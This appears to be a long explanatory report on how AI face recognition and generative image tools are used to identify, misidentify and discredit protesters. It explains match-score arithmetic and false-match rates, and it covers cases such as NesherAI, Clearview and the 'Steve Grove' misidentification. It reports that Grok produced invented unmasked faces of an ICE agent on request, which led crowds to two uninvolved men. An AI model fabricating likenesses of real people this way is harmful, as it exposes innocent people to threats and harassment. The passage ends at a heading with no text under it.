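# AI-generated and manipulated images of protesters: identification, misattribution, discrediting and countermeasures

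## How photographs of demonstrators are used against them

People photograph and film almost every street protest, and much of what they record ends up online. The pictures come from journalists, police officers, passers-by, opponents and the demonstrators themselves. Anyone hostile to the people in a public picture can use it to identify or discredit them. Identifying a demonstrator means finding a name for the face and passing it to an employer, a university, the police or a crowd of strangers. Discrediting means making a demonstrator or a whole movement look violent, foolish or dishonest, if necessary by changing the picture or inventing a new one. People now use artificial intelligence for both. Face recognition software compares a face in a crowd with photographs that are already labelled with names. Generative models, which can produce images from a written request, can alter part of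 a real photograph or invent a whole scene.

Both the demonstrators and the people who use photographs against them come from every political camp. In the past decade the targets have included white nationalists in Charlottesville, rioters at the US Capitol, students protesting against Israel's war in Gaza, opponents of American immigration raids and British marchers against small-boat migration.

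### One photograph and its two uses

On 17 June 2016 a photographer photographed demonstrators near the French embassy in London. They were protesting because France had refused entry to a convoy with supplies for migrants in the Calais camp known as the Jungle. A woman in a blue sweater stood among signs reading "Refugees welcome here". The stock photo agency Alamy added the picture to its library with a caption giving the place, date and cause.

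Ten years later, the stock photo of a woman in a blue sweater holding a "Refugees Welcome Here" sign resurfaced on X in altered form. Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) reports that someone had used an AI tool to put a different woman into the sweater. The altered image was posted beside a real still from a video of the French protests of October 2026, some of which ended in looting. The still shows a blonde woman in front of a shop with a broken window. In the video she argues with a crowd and carries no sign. The pairing made the two images appear to show the same person, a refugee campaigner at the scene of the looting. The aim may have been to mock her or to link her supposed cause to the looters. In either case, the post gave her a placard she had never held and left out the stock library's caption, which would have cleared up the confusion.

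A photograph that shows a demonstrator's face at a known place and date can help someone find their name, and people have been identified from less. In January 2025, a video from a New York rally against Israel showed a woman whose mask and headscarf left only her eyes visible. Within days, photographs of her whole face were circulating online with her name and employer, and a small technology company boasted that its face recognition tool had identified her. According to ABC News' *Private groups work to identify, report student protesters for possible deportation*, the groups that spread her picture said her employer soon fired her. An employee of her former employer confirmed that she had not worked there since early that year. Nobody had charged her with any wrongdoing.

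Photographs of demonstrators can be used to identify or discredit them. Identifying a demonstrator requires a real picture and the right name, and a wrong name harms a stranger. A picture used to discredit demonstrators can be fabricated, and the person in it need not exist, as long as viewers believe what they see. Masks and blurred faces make demonstrators harder to identify but do not protect them against invented scenes.

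### What the terms mean

An *AI-altered image* is a real photograph or video that someone has partly changed with an AI tool, like the London picture with its new face. An *AI-generated image* is made entirely by an AI model and shows a scene that no camera recorded, though the surrounding event may be real. Hundreds of people did protest in Portsmouth on 6 September 2026, but the two pictures of anti-migrant protesters in Full Fact's *Fake images of Portsmouth small boats protest circulate online* (2026) were AI-generated. So was the picture of Trump supporters punching a woman in Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows Moment Woman Wearing 'Release the Epstein Files' Shirt* (2026).

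*Relabelled footage* is real footage that someone presents with a false place, date, cause or name, which requires no AI. Passing off the London photograph as Paris in 2026 would have been relabelling even if nobody had altered the face. *Misattribution* means linking a picture, an act or a name to the wrong person or event. After the white nationalist rally in Charlottesville in 2017, internet users wrongly identified a marcher in an Arkansas engineering shirt as Kyle Quinn, an engineering assistant. Quinn spent a weekend in hiding from the abuse, as ProPublica's *Info Wars* recounts.

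*Doxxing* (or doxing) means publishing someone's identity or private details without consent, in a way that exposes them to harm, as happened to the New York marcher. People disagree about what counts as doxxing, largely because few accept the word for what they do themselves. *Doxxing Safety Pt I* (Barnett, 2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, counts a disclosure as doxxing only if it is intended to cause bullying, harassment, intimidation or some further chain of harm. A group that publishes names "to warn the public" could then deny that it doxxes anyone. That defence is weaker if the definition depends on exposure to harm instead of intent.

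Officials at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) have stretched the term "doxxing" to cover filming federal agents and posting the videos. In *ICE's Unconstitutional Double Standard for Protesters*, Berkman and Livingston (2026) argue that publishing the name and face of an officer at work on a public street is not doxxing, and that the US Constitution generally protects it. They acknowledge that publishing other personal details raises harder questions.

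### Who does this, and what they say they want

Governments mostly use photographs of demonstrators to identify them, and usually give crime as the reason. In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, told Congress that his department had used face recognition on people gathered outside Delaney Hall, an immigration detention centre in New Jersey. Mullin told those who attack officers or their vehicles that "we will find you, we will arrest you", but his list of offenders began with people who "verbally assault" officers. Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, had said in January that he wanted a database of people arrested at protests against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and promised to "make them famous" by telling their employers, neighbourhoods and schools.

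DHS denies keeping a database of "domestic terrorists". Todd Lyons, then acting director of ICE, also denied in a letter to members of Congress that his agency had a database of protesters (NPR, *ICE denies having a protester database*, 2026). He acknowledged in the letter that ICE keeps records of encounters with people it never arrested.

Some governments use photographs of demonstrators to detain them preemptively. Rest of World's *The changing face of protest* describes a Russian woman whom Moscow police matched to a photograph from her detention at an anti-war protest a month earlier. Another protest was taking place that day, and police held her for several hours although she had no plans to attend it.

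Governments also use altered images to discredit people. Huamani (2026), in *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, reports that the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrested civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong in January 2026, and that a White House official responded to criticism by promising that the "memes will continue".

Political groups that identify protesters tend to speak of accountability. Eliyahu Hawila, the software engineer who built the tool used on the New York marcher, has forwarded protesters' names to groups that want them deported, disciplined or fired. He accepts that protesters may have a right to speak but says this does not spare them "the consequences of society". Betar, a right-wing Jewish group, said it had put some people identified with the tool on a list of people it wanted the Trump administration to deport. DHS said ICE was not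 working with Betar.

GBH News (2025) reported that Canary Mission, an anonymous organisation, publishes dossiers on individual protesters with their names and faces, and has asked supporters on campuses for photographs. The organisation says its purpose is to expose antisemitism. The Algemeiner's *Covert Watchdog Group Opens Up About Efforts to Expose Antisemitism, Anti-Israel Hatred* (2024) describes it sympathetically as a watchdog, but notes that critics call its work doxing.

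An Ohio woman who uses the name Fallon told ProPublica in 2017 that she and other anti-fascists publicly identify neo-Nazis so that communities can protect themselves. She compared the practice to a sex offender registry. Her opponents were using the same tactic with less care. One user of a pro-Trump chat server posted identifying details of thousands of people who had signed a petition against Trump and labelled them all "antifa".

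Online crowds form to identify people who took part in a single event. The best known, Sedition Hunters, describes itself as a global community that helps the FBI and police in Washington find people who allegedly committed crimes in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

Some people target protesters for money. Drop Site News' *Meet the Top “Content” Producers Linked to Canary Mission* says that an Israeli nonprofit paid a writer who supplied material for Canary Mission's dossiers. In Kenya, paid networks have targeted protesters. Some people who post fabricated protest videos may have no political motive. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks viral AI videos, told Huamani that most of the fakes about ICE probably come from accounts seeking clicks.

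Individuals also use photographs to pursue private grievances. At Columbia University, a student photographed classmates and blamed them for fliers celebrating the Hamas attack of 2023. One of them, a British graduate student, told ABC News that he had nothing to do with the fliers and was worried about who now had his picture.

### The case for naming people who commit crimes

Some of these identifications are ordinary police work. A crowd can hide someone who hits an officer or smashes a window, and the victim has the same claim to justice as the victim of any other crime. After a 2020 protest at Lafayette Square in Washington, police were looking for a man accused of assaulting an officer. He had wrestled free and disappeared. An officer found his image on Twitter, and investigators ran it through a face recognition system, got a match and arrested him. They might never have identified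 him otherwise, according to the news report reproduced in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Facial recognition used to identify Lafayette Square protester accused of assault*.

After the Capitol riot, the FBI repeatedly relied on tips from volunteers who combed through the footage. By August 2021, prosecutors had filed more than 575 federal criminal complaints, and at least 13 of the cases mention Sedition Hunters by name, Michigan Public (2021) reported. The volunteers gave their findings to investigators, who then had to satisfy a court.

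Governments apply the same reasoning to masks. The British government's factsheet on public order offences under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) refers to protesters "seeking to avoid criminal liability by concealing their identity". American politicians have called mask bans essential for punishing violence and property damage. Privacy experts and activists quoted by The Marshall Project (2024) say such bans could chill speech and leave protesters open to harassment by political opponents. Liberty's *Protest rights*, a British campaign page, gives the example of Hong Kong and Uyghur dissidents, who cover their faces because they fear reprisals from the states they criticise. A ban would apply to them as well as to people who wear masks to commit violence.

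How far crime can justify a face recognition search depends on what prompted the search. At Lafayette Square, the search followed an alleged assault. In South Florida, police ran pictures from the 2020 protests over George Floyd's death through face recognition without citing any crime, according to records that journalists obtained and Biometric Update described. Lyons says in his letter that ICE gathers identifying information where it reasonably suspects a violation of federal law or has safety concerns. Scarlet Kim of the American Civil Liberties Union replied, in NPR's report, that senior officials have treated filming agents as a potential crime. If so, ICE's condition excludes very few people.

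Homan's plan is even harder to defend as law enforcement, since notifying a school or an employer does nothing to prosecute anyone. Berkman and Livingston accept that the constitutional right to protest does not protect violence, and that officials may criticise people in public. But they argue that a government that may not punish speech may not pressure employers to punish it either. That argument applies only to the state, not to Hawila or Fallon. For private groups, the stronger objection comes from the law professor Danielle Citron, who told ProPublica that doxxing gives people permission "to go outside the law and punish each other", whoever the target is.

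### Why protest pictures are unusually exposed

A picture of a march may show hundreds of strangers, and it links each of them to a place, a time and a political opinion. Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*, point out that such pictures also capture bystanders, and that AI systems can match what they show against images on other platforms. This can happen years later, when a person who had judged it safe to march may face a different government or a better search tool.

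Cameras can record number plates as well as faces. In January 2026 Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist in Portland, Maine, stopped the car for a few minutes to watch immigration agents at work and noticed one of them photographing another observer's number plate. Hours later Pantos's spouse, who owned the car, got a call from a man who said he was from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He warned that people who watched agents like this were going onto a "domestic terrorist watch list". DHS declined to comment on the couple's account.

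Demonstrators want an audience, so they cannot simply keep cameras away. The Skinny's *To Protest & Post* concedes that being seen is arguably the reason for going to a protest, but argues that surveillance and anti-terrorism laws have made being seen riskier. Opponents want to identify the marchers, who often want to identify the police in turn. In Portland, Oregon, a man named Howell began building a face recognition tool to identify police officers after being tear-gassed in 2020. The tool could identify about a fifth of the city's force, according to Biometric Update. The police had replaced name tags with numbers to prevent officers from being doxxed.

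### What was possible before generative AI

Most of the cases of identification above did not involve generative AI. In 2017, Fallon's group identified people by hand, using public records and what those people had revealed about themselves online. By 2020, police in Florida and Washington were running protest pictures through face recognition. Relabelling a photograph requires only a false caption. Before generative AI, doctoring a photograph convincingly took skill and time, and almost no one could make a convincing video of an event that never happened.

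Generative models removed most of that labour. A person with no training can now generate an altered face or a picture of a whole riot. The models can also generate a possible version of the covered part of a masked face, and internet users have mistaken one such image for a true likeness and wrongly named the person as "Steve Grove". After an ICE officer shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026, several AI-generated videos showed women driving away from ICE officers who had told them to stop. Others showed people shouting at officers or throwing food in their faces. Carrasco, judging as a practitioner rather than from measurements, thinks that opponents of ICE watched some of these as "fan fiction", hoping to see real resistance, and that most viewers cannot tell that they are fake. If so, a fake made to please a movement's supporters can also give its opponents a picture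 of protesters assaulting officers.

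## Matching a protester's face to photographs on the web

The opponents who named the masked woman at the New York rally in January 2025 credited software that works on the same principle as the products police forces buy and the face search sites open to anyone. A user supplies a picture of an unknown face, and the software searches a large collection of photographs, called the gallery, for similar faces. Engineers call this a one-to-many search. Unlocking a phone is an easier, one-to-one task, because the phone only has to check whether a face matches its owner's.

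### From a face to a list of candidates

The software first finds and crops each face in the picture. It then rotates and scales each crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions, a step called alignment. A neural network turns the aligned face into a face embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. No single number has an obvious meaning, such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network on huge sets of labelled photographs until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people.

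The operator has already computed an embedding for every photograph in the gallery. A search therefore comes down to comparing one list of numbers with many others, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The product a · b multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more similar faces. For example, with embeddings of only three numbers, (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.96 against (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0.48 against (0, 0.6, 0.8).

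The owner of the system decides what to do with the scores. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from developers around the world, described two policies in *Face Recognition* (2026). Under the "lights out" policy, the software treats any photograph scoring above a threshold as a match. Under the "investigation" policy, there is no threshold. The software sorts the gallery by score and gives the top few candidates to a person for review, however low their scores. Grother's example lists eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would have left only the first.

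The same similarity score can mean different things in different face recognition products, and a score is not the probability of a match. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 scored the pair at 0.4118, which photographs of two different people reach less than once in two million comparisons. An algorithm from 2014 gave a higher score, 0.562, but different people reached that score once in every 500 comparisons, so it counted as a failed match. A screenshot of a high score is therefore weak evidence unless the viewer knows how often photographs of different people reach that score.

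A correct match may not give the person's name, because it only links the face to another photograph and any text that came with it. Grother's examples include a LinkedIn profile, which probably gives a name, and the third face in a picture from a royal wedding, where someone would still have to work out which guest is which.

The public can run such searches on PimEyes, a website marketed as a way for people to monitor their own presence online. Michigan Public (2023) published pictures that the site had returned, some of which showed people unrelated to the search. PimEyes has drawn criticism as a tool for stalkers and for collecting images of children. The journalist Kashmir Hill said that if everyone used such tools in public, someone who bumped into a stranger on a train could photograph and identify the stranger, then name them online.

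Each of these tools returns a list of candidates ranked by their similarity to the protester's face. If the gallery has no photograph of the protester, someone else ranks first. Even when the protester is in the gallery, a close relative can be mistaken for them. Grother showed that identical twins commonly score above the threshold for a match, and about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. Confirming that a candidate is the protester requires evidence from outside the search, such as proof that the candidate was in the city that day.

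### The arithmetic of a very large gallery

A threshold that works well for a small gallery can fail badly for a large one. Let f be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. A search against N photographs of other people will produce fN false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

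*Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, 2026) puts the false match rate of systems in use at one in a million or lower. The calculations below use a rate of one in a million.

| Photographs in the gallery | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 935 | 0.0009 | 0.09% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | over 99.99% |
| 70 billion | 70,000 | practically certain |

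The last row uses the gallery size that Clearview AI reports. Clearview is a New York company that collects photographs from public websites and sells face searches to government agencies. *Clearview AI*, a company profile by Biometric Update, gives the figure as "70+ billion public images". Other accounts give 30 billion or 50 billion, which would mean 30,000 or 50,000 false matches at the same rate. All these sizes appear to come from the company, and the false match rate in the table is a conventional test setting, not a measurement of Clearview's software.

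The comparisons are not independent, because seventy billion photographs must include many pictures of the same people. If one stranger closely resembles the protester, dozens of that stranger's pictures may score above the threshold. The 70,000 false matches could therefore belong to far fewer than 70,000 people. The average number of false matches is still fN, as long as f is the right rate for this face and gallery. The formula for the chance of at least one false match assumes independence, but with an average of 70,000, the clustering would have to be extreme to make a difference.

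The right value of f also varies from face to face. Grother reported that one algorithm, at a fixed threshold, wrongly matched pairs of young men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. If the protester were a young man born in Vietnam, he would get far more false matches from a gallery of people of similar origin.

An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss more true matches. For a search of 70 billion photographs to return only one false match on average, f would have to be about 1.4 in 100 billion. The tests that Dai and colleagues describe could not confirm such a rate. They built one from photographs of real people that can measure a rate of one in 100 million, but at that rate a search of 70 billion photographs would still return about 700 false matches. They cite a rule of thumb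 that a test needs enough comparisons to produce at least ten expected false matches. For a rate of 1.4 in 100 billion, that would take about 700 billion comparisons and, by their formula, photographs of roughly 1.2 million different people.

The best algorithms produce far fewer than one false match per million comparisons on good photographs. In its one-to-many test, NIST sets the threshold so that three in every 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery return a false match, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. If the gallery holds 12 million faces and the comparisons are independent, that is about one false match in four billion comparisons. Searching 70 billion photographs at the same threshold would return 17 or 18 false matches.

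Those 17 or 18 strangers do more harm if the protester is not in the gallery. Every entry is then wrong, but the first may still look convincing because the best match among millions can score highly. If the protester is in the gallery, their own pictures will usually score higher than the strangers' and fill the top of the list.

The same problem arises when police try to identify a whole crowd. Suppose they run the faces of 10,000 marchers against a gallery of mugshots that includes 100 of them. At three false alarms per 1,000 searches, the 9,900 marchers not in the gallery produce about 30 false hits. Even if the software correctly identifies all 100 who are in it, almost a quarter of the hits are wrong. If only ten of the marchers are in the gallery, three quarters of the hits are wrong with the same software and threshold.

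### Measured accuracy

Measured error rates for face recognition are very low when the subjects cooperate in being photographed. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reports that the Japanese company NEC had the best score in NIST's March 2025 update on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07%. Another company, Keyless, matched webcam pictures to a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots and put the right person first in 99.93% of searches. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, and a match did not have to reach a minimum similarity score.

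IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier of face recognition to governments, announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot identification tests. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The tests are independent, but the company's announcement gives rankings without error rates.

Grother says a face search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with a high score, from pictures in which he was in shadow, had his head tipped far up or down, or was in full profile. Most or all of the algorithms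 still failed on a few of his photographs. This was a demonstration using chosen pictures of one man, but it suggests that turning away from the camera protects people less than it used to.

Identifying a demonstrator from a news clip is harder than identifying a suspect from a posed mugshot. The closest NIST test, *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025), measured how well 31 algorithms from 11 developers found people in several kinds of footage, including video journalism. On video journalism, the best algorithm missed 20% of people at a threshold that produced 100 false positives, even though the gallery held only 935 people. At airport gates, in a sports arena and in other staged settings, the best miss rates ranged from zero to 5%. Hom and colleagues attribute the difference to faces turned well away from the camera and to informal gallery pictures. Matching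 protest footage to photographs scraped from social media involves both problems. The technology has improved quickly, though. In 2015, the best miss rate on the same kind of news video was 62%.

Distance and blur also make faces harder to match. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, software could recognise people at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. Motion, poor light and heavy compression remove detail. Video can work better than a still photograph because the software can pick the clearest frame.

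A bad picture can produce a wrong match as well as no match. Grother showed an image only 32 pixels by 24 that received a high score against a picture of a different person, probably because it had too little detail to tell the two apart. When the head is turned, the software misses more true matches and accepts more false ones. For a small, blurred face at the back of a crowd, the false match rate f may therefore be much higher than any benchmark suggests. The expected number of strangers on the list, fN, rises in proportion, so if the blur makes false matches ten times as likely, the list contains ten times as many strangers.

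In July 2020 NIST found that even the best of 89 commercial algorithms failed to match between 5% and 50% of masked faces to unmasked photographs of the same person. The tests compared one pair of photographs at a time, and the masks were added digitally. By November, after developers had started training algorithms on masked faces, error rates had fallen by about a quarter on average but remained well above those for uncovered faces, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. These 2020 tests are still NIST's main evidence on masks, and current algorithms are probably better. But searching millions of faces is harder than comparing a single pair, and a mask worn with a headscarf covers more than a mask alone.

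Accuracy figures from outside NIST need more caution. Many developers test their software on public sets of photographs, and Dai and colleagues showed that widely used sets include people who also appear in the training data. Their software flagged 14.3% of the 3,531 people in IJB-C, a commonly used benchmark, as also present in a large training collection, even though the makers of that collection had tried to remove the overlap. When people checked 100 of the flagged cases by hand, they confirmed 69.2%, which implies a true overlap of about 10%.

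Overlap between the people in the training and test data inflates measured accuracy because testers use the highest-scoring pairs of strangers to set the match threshold. Training teaches a network to separate the faces it has seen, so pairs of similar-looking strangers from the training data score too low, and the threshold is set too low as a result. The software then rejects few true matches and looks very accurate. Dai and colleagues tested the same model before and after removing the overlapping people from a test set in which nearly nine in ten had been flagged as overlapping. After the removal, the share of true matches that the model missed rose 3.6 times at a false match rate of one in 10,000, and 13.9 times at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect. A benchmark with less overlap would presumably be less distorted.

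NIST keeps its test photographs away from developers, which makes this error much less likely in its own results. The finding matters more for companies that quote their scores on public benchmarks. Large training collections consist mostly of photographs of celebrities, which most demonstrators are not. An operator who copied a threshold from a contaminated test would also get more false matches on the street than the test indicated.

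### Private searches for masked protesters

The tool behind the New York case is NesherAI, made by Eliyahu Hawila's company, Stellar Technologies, which started in his Brooklyn apartment. The woman's name was probably right, since someone at her former workplace recognised it. But only Stellar says that its software found her, and nobody has published how many other faces it tried or how often it was wrong, so this one apparent success doesn't establish an error rate. Neither Stellar nor Clearview was among the companies in NIST's video test.

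Hawila demonstrated the tool in 2025 for an Associated Press reporter, whose story ABC News carried. He stopped several times to adjust the code, explaining that the program had just taken in thousands more photographs scraped from social media. After a delay, it matched a screenshot of a fully masked protester who had confronted Hawila at a march to publicity photographs of a woman described online as a New York artist. Hawila said he planned to accuse her of assault to the police. The story contains no confirmation that the artist was the protester, so he may have been planning to accuse the wrong woman.

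Hawila says he is after people who come to the United States on student visas and then cause "civil unrest", assault people on the streets or chant for people's deaths. Some of the groups pressing for deportations say they are interested in students who took over campus buildings or incited violence against Jewish students. A face match can show at most that someone was at a march, not that they did any of these things.

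Before the Columbia graduate student Mahmoud Khalil was arrested on 8 March 2025, a Betar spokesman said Khalil topped the group's deportation list. The list covered foreign students and academics at nine universities, and Betar said some of them had been identified with NesherAI. The group also said it had submitted the list to officials including Marco Rubio, the incoming Secretary of State, who later revoked Khalil's visa. Khalil had helped lead the Columbia protests, so Betar probably did not need the software to identify him.

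It is not known whether the list led to any arrests. DHS denied that ICE was working with Betar and said the agency had received no tips from the group through its hotline. It would not say how it handled reports from outside groups in general. Asked whether such groups were supplying names, Rubio declined to explain how the government found the students. Other campaigners asked their followers to report foreign students directly to ICE, which a classmate who recognises a face can do without any software. The president of Mothers Against Campus Antisemitism posted the request, with a link to the tip line, to more than 60,000 Facebook followers.

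Abed Ayoub of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee worries that the groups will single out students who did nothing wrong, and says the government is "outsourcing surveillance". Sejal Zota, a lawyer who represents activists in a suit against Clearview, points out that critics have focused on the state because they think of it as the one tracking dissent. The war in Gaza has led to private exposure campaigns on both sides, including some that named Israeli soldiers who had filmed themselves on the battlefield.

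### Federal agents and the Minnesota 15

Federal agencies have better tools and larger budgets than Hawila, and they can make arrests. Markwayne Mullin's admission about Delaney Hall confirmed that DHS uses face recognition on people at protests. A criminal case in Minneapolis shows one search in more detail.

Federal prosecutors charged 15 people with conspiracy over protests against ICE's operations in the city. Unicorn Riot's *DHS Facial Recognition Software Used Against Minnesota 15*, a report sympathetic to the defendants, describes how agents searched for one of them, Isaac Sant. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of ICE, had joined a group called Whipple Watch on the messaging app Signal. Sant posted a selfie there that showed his face bruised by rubber bullets. The agent downloaded the picture and ran it through Clearview. The report on the search,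 dated 21 January 2026, is now a court exhibit.

The case shows how far agents will go to get a usable photograph, but it does not test whether software can identify masked people in a crowd, because a selfie, with a large face looking straight at the camera, is close to ideal input. The dispute is over how many searches the government ran, and Unicorn Riot does not report that Clearview found the wrong man. In a motion of 13 August 2026, Sant's lawyer, Kevin Riach, wrote that the government had handed over only two Clearview results from the operations concerned. He argued that it had run many more searches on protesters and should disclose them all. Without them, the defence cannot see how often the software suggested someone else.

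HSI signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. Unicorn Riot puts the DHS contract at $3 million. The contract describes the product as "independently tested facial image search technology" with more than 50 billion images. No independent test described here used a gallery close to that size. Clearview's gallery is more than 4,000 times as large as NIST's set of 12 million mugshots, and its web photographs are less uniform than mugshots.

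ICE officers can also use the Mobile Fortify app, which runs on NEC's technology. They use it on suspected immigration violators and "increasingly" on protesters, according to a news item on the same page as Biometric Update's *Clearview launches facial recognition tools to deblur images and remove masks*. NEC's score of 0.07% came from mugshots and does not apply to an officer's picture of someone moving through a crowd. Clearview's tools create a separate problem because they alter the image before the search, so a model has partly invented the face being matched.

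### From a match to a profile

Once a face search has produced a candidate, somebody usually has to look up the person's details by hand. Clearview is testing a prototype, InquiryIQ, that would automate much of this work. According to Gulf News' *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, which draws on a report in WIRED, the tool starts from the result of a face search, searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates, and organises what it finds for an investigator. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, calls this "identity intelligence".

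Clearview says that it has not released InquiryIQ to law enforcement and that a person would have to verify what the tool finds. The company describes it as an "analyst assistant" that spares investigators repetitive work, and argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how they reached a conclusion. The tool is a prototype with no published error rates.

Mistaken matches may be hard to detect. If the face search picks the wrong person, the tool will still collect true facts about that person, and a profile that lists a job and friends looks more convincing than a photograph alone. These details do not confirm the match, because almost anyone has a job and friends. Useful evidence would connect the candidate with the protest or rule the candidate out.

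Investigators have made this mistake without any such tool. A Tennessee woman, Angela Lipps, spent more than three months in jail after Clearview matched her to a suspect in a bank fraud in Fargo. By her account, a detective looked at her driving licence and social media and agreed with the match, and nobody questioned her before police obtained the warrant.

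## Using AI to fill in a masked or blurred face

Face search tools need a visible face, but demonstrators often cover theirs or appear only as a blur at the back of a crowd. A generative model can supply the missing part. *Inpainting* means filling a missing or covered part of an image with plausible content, such as when a user asks a chatbot to remove a man's mask. *AI enhancement* means using a model to sharpen, enlarge or restore a poor image, which can add details that the camera didn't record. Both produce a clean, natural-looking face that people can post online or run through a search tool, but neither reliably reproduces the person's real face.

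### Many faces fit the same picture

A mask, a blur or a long distance hides information about a face, so many different faces would produce the same image. Recovering the original face is what mathematicians call an ill-posed problem. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to enlarging small faces. In their experiments, the researchers shrank portraits from 128 by 128 pixels to 16 by 16. Each remaining pixel summarises about 64 of the original ones, and any other 64 that blend into the same shade would give the same small picture.

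A mask removes even more information. The image shows nothing of the nose, mouth and chin except a hint of their shape under the cloth, so any lower face that joins smoothly to the visible eyes and forehead could be the right one.

The model's training photographs determine which faces it is likely to produce. A diffusion model, one common type of image generator, starts from random noise and removes it in small steps (2,000 of them in the software of dos Santos and colleagues), using the visible pixels as a guide. In training, it learned what sort of jaw usually goes with a given pair of eyes and skin tone. Different starting noise produces a different face that fits the visible part equally well. Dos Santos and colleagues generate two versions of each face and average them to make the result more stable.

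The AI's guess is better than a random face because the upper half of a face gives some indication of age, sex and ancestry. The result will probably look like someone who could have been behind the mask, which may convince a viewer, but thousands of people fit the same description.

Mistakes in AI-enhanced images are easy to spot when people know what the hidden thing looks like, but viewers have no photograph of a masked stranger to check the result against. Such a check was possible after Alex Pretti was killed in a second fatal shooting in Minneapolis in January 2026, because the Department of Homeland Security released a photograph of a confiscated gun. Internet users enhanced blurry footage to find the gun, and their tools drew a sharp, detailed weapon that did not match the photograph, according to CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings*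 (2026). Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat told the broadcaster that the tools fill gaps with what they have learned from pictures of other people.

### The "unmasking" of the Minneapolis agent

On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car. Bystanders filmed the shooting, but the agent wore a mask. Users of X soon began uploading frames from the footage and asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask, which it did. In *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, Tuquero (2026) traced the pictures to a single bystander's video in which the agent's face stayed covered throughout. The pictures differed. In one, the man held a phone and pointed with his free hand; in others he smiled, or had both hands on the phone.

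Versions made with other AI tools spread on TikTok and Instagram, and at least one post drew more than a million views, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). By that night, users had attached a name to the face. A Facebook post quoted by Thompson (2026) in *Fact Check* showed one of the invented faces, gave a phone number for the county prosecutor and urged readers to demand the prosecution of "Steve Grove".

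Nobody has established where the name came from. Renée DiResta, an expert on disinformation, told one of the men affected that users had probably run an invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) repeats this explanation. Tuquero found that Steven Grove, a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, resembled the man in the AI images, which supports DiResta's explanation because a search for an invented face may well return a lookalike. But Gizmodo pointed out that the publisher of the main newspaper in Minneapolis is also called Steve Grove, and that the rumour may have started with him.

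Both men were harmed as a result. The gun shop owner woke on 8 January to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. He said he had never worked for ICE, had spent the previous day at his shop or at home, and had 20 inches of hair. He never went by "Steve". He and his family received threats, and Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

The other Steve Grove is chief executive and publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. "Let's find his address and whole history", one post urged, and thousands more followed. People who believed the story accused the newspaper of hiding the truth about its publisher and called for a boycott. An X account that covers crime in Minneapolis told its 155,000 followers that Grove and the paper were complicit in the shooting. The *Star Tribune* blamed a "coordinated online disinformation campaign", according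 to MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. By DiResta's explanation, many angry people with access to the same free tools could have produced the same result without coordinating.

The *Star Tribune* named the agent as Jonathan Ross the next day. Two public sources had identified him. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had said that a driver dragged the agent with a car in June, and a federal court filing about that incident named Ross. The invented faces had led people to two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. In October 2026, Good's partner and her brother sued Ross and six current or former officials. The suit alleges that he fired as Good was driving away; DHS says that he acted in self-defence (Newsweek's *Race against clock to serve ice agent in Renée good killing* (2026)).

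### The enhanced picture of the Kirk suspect

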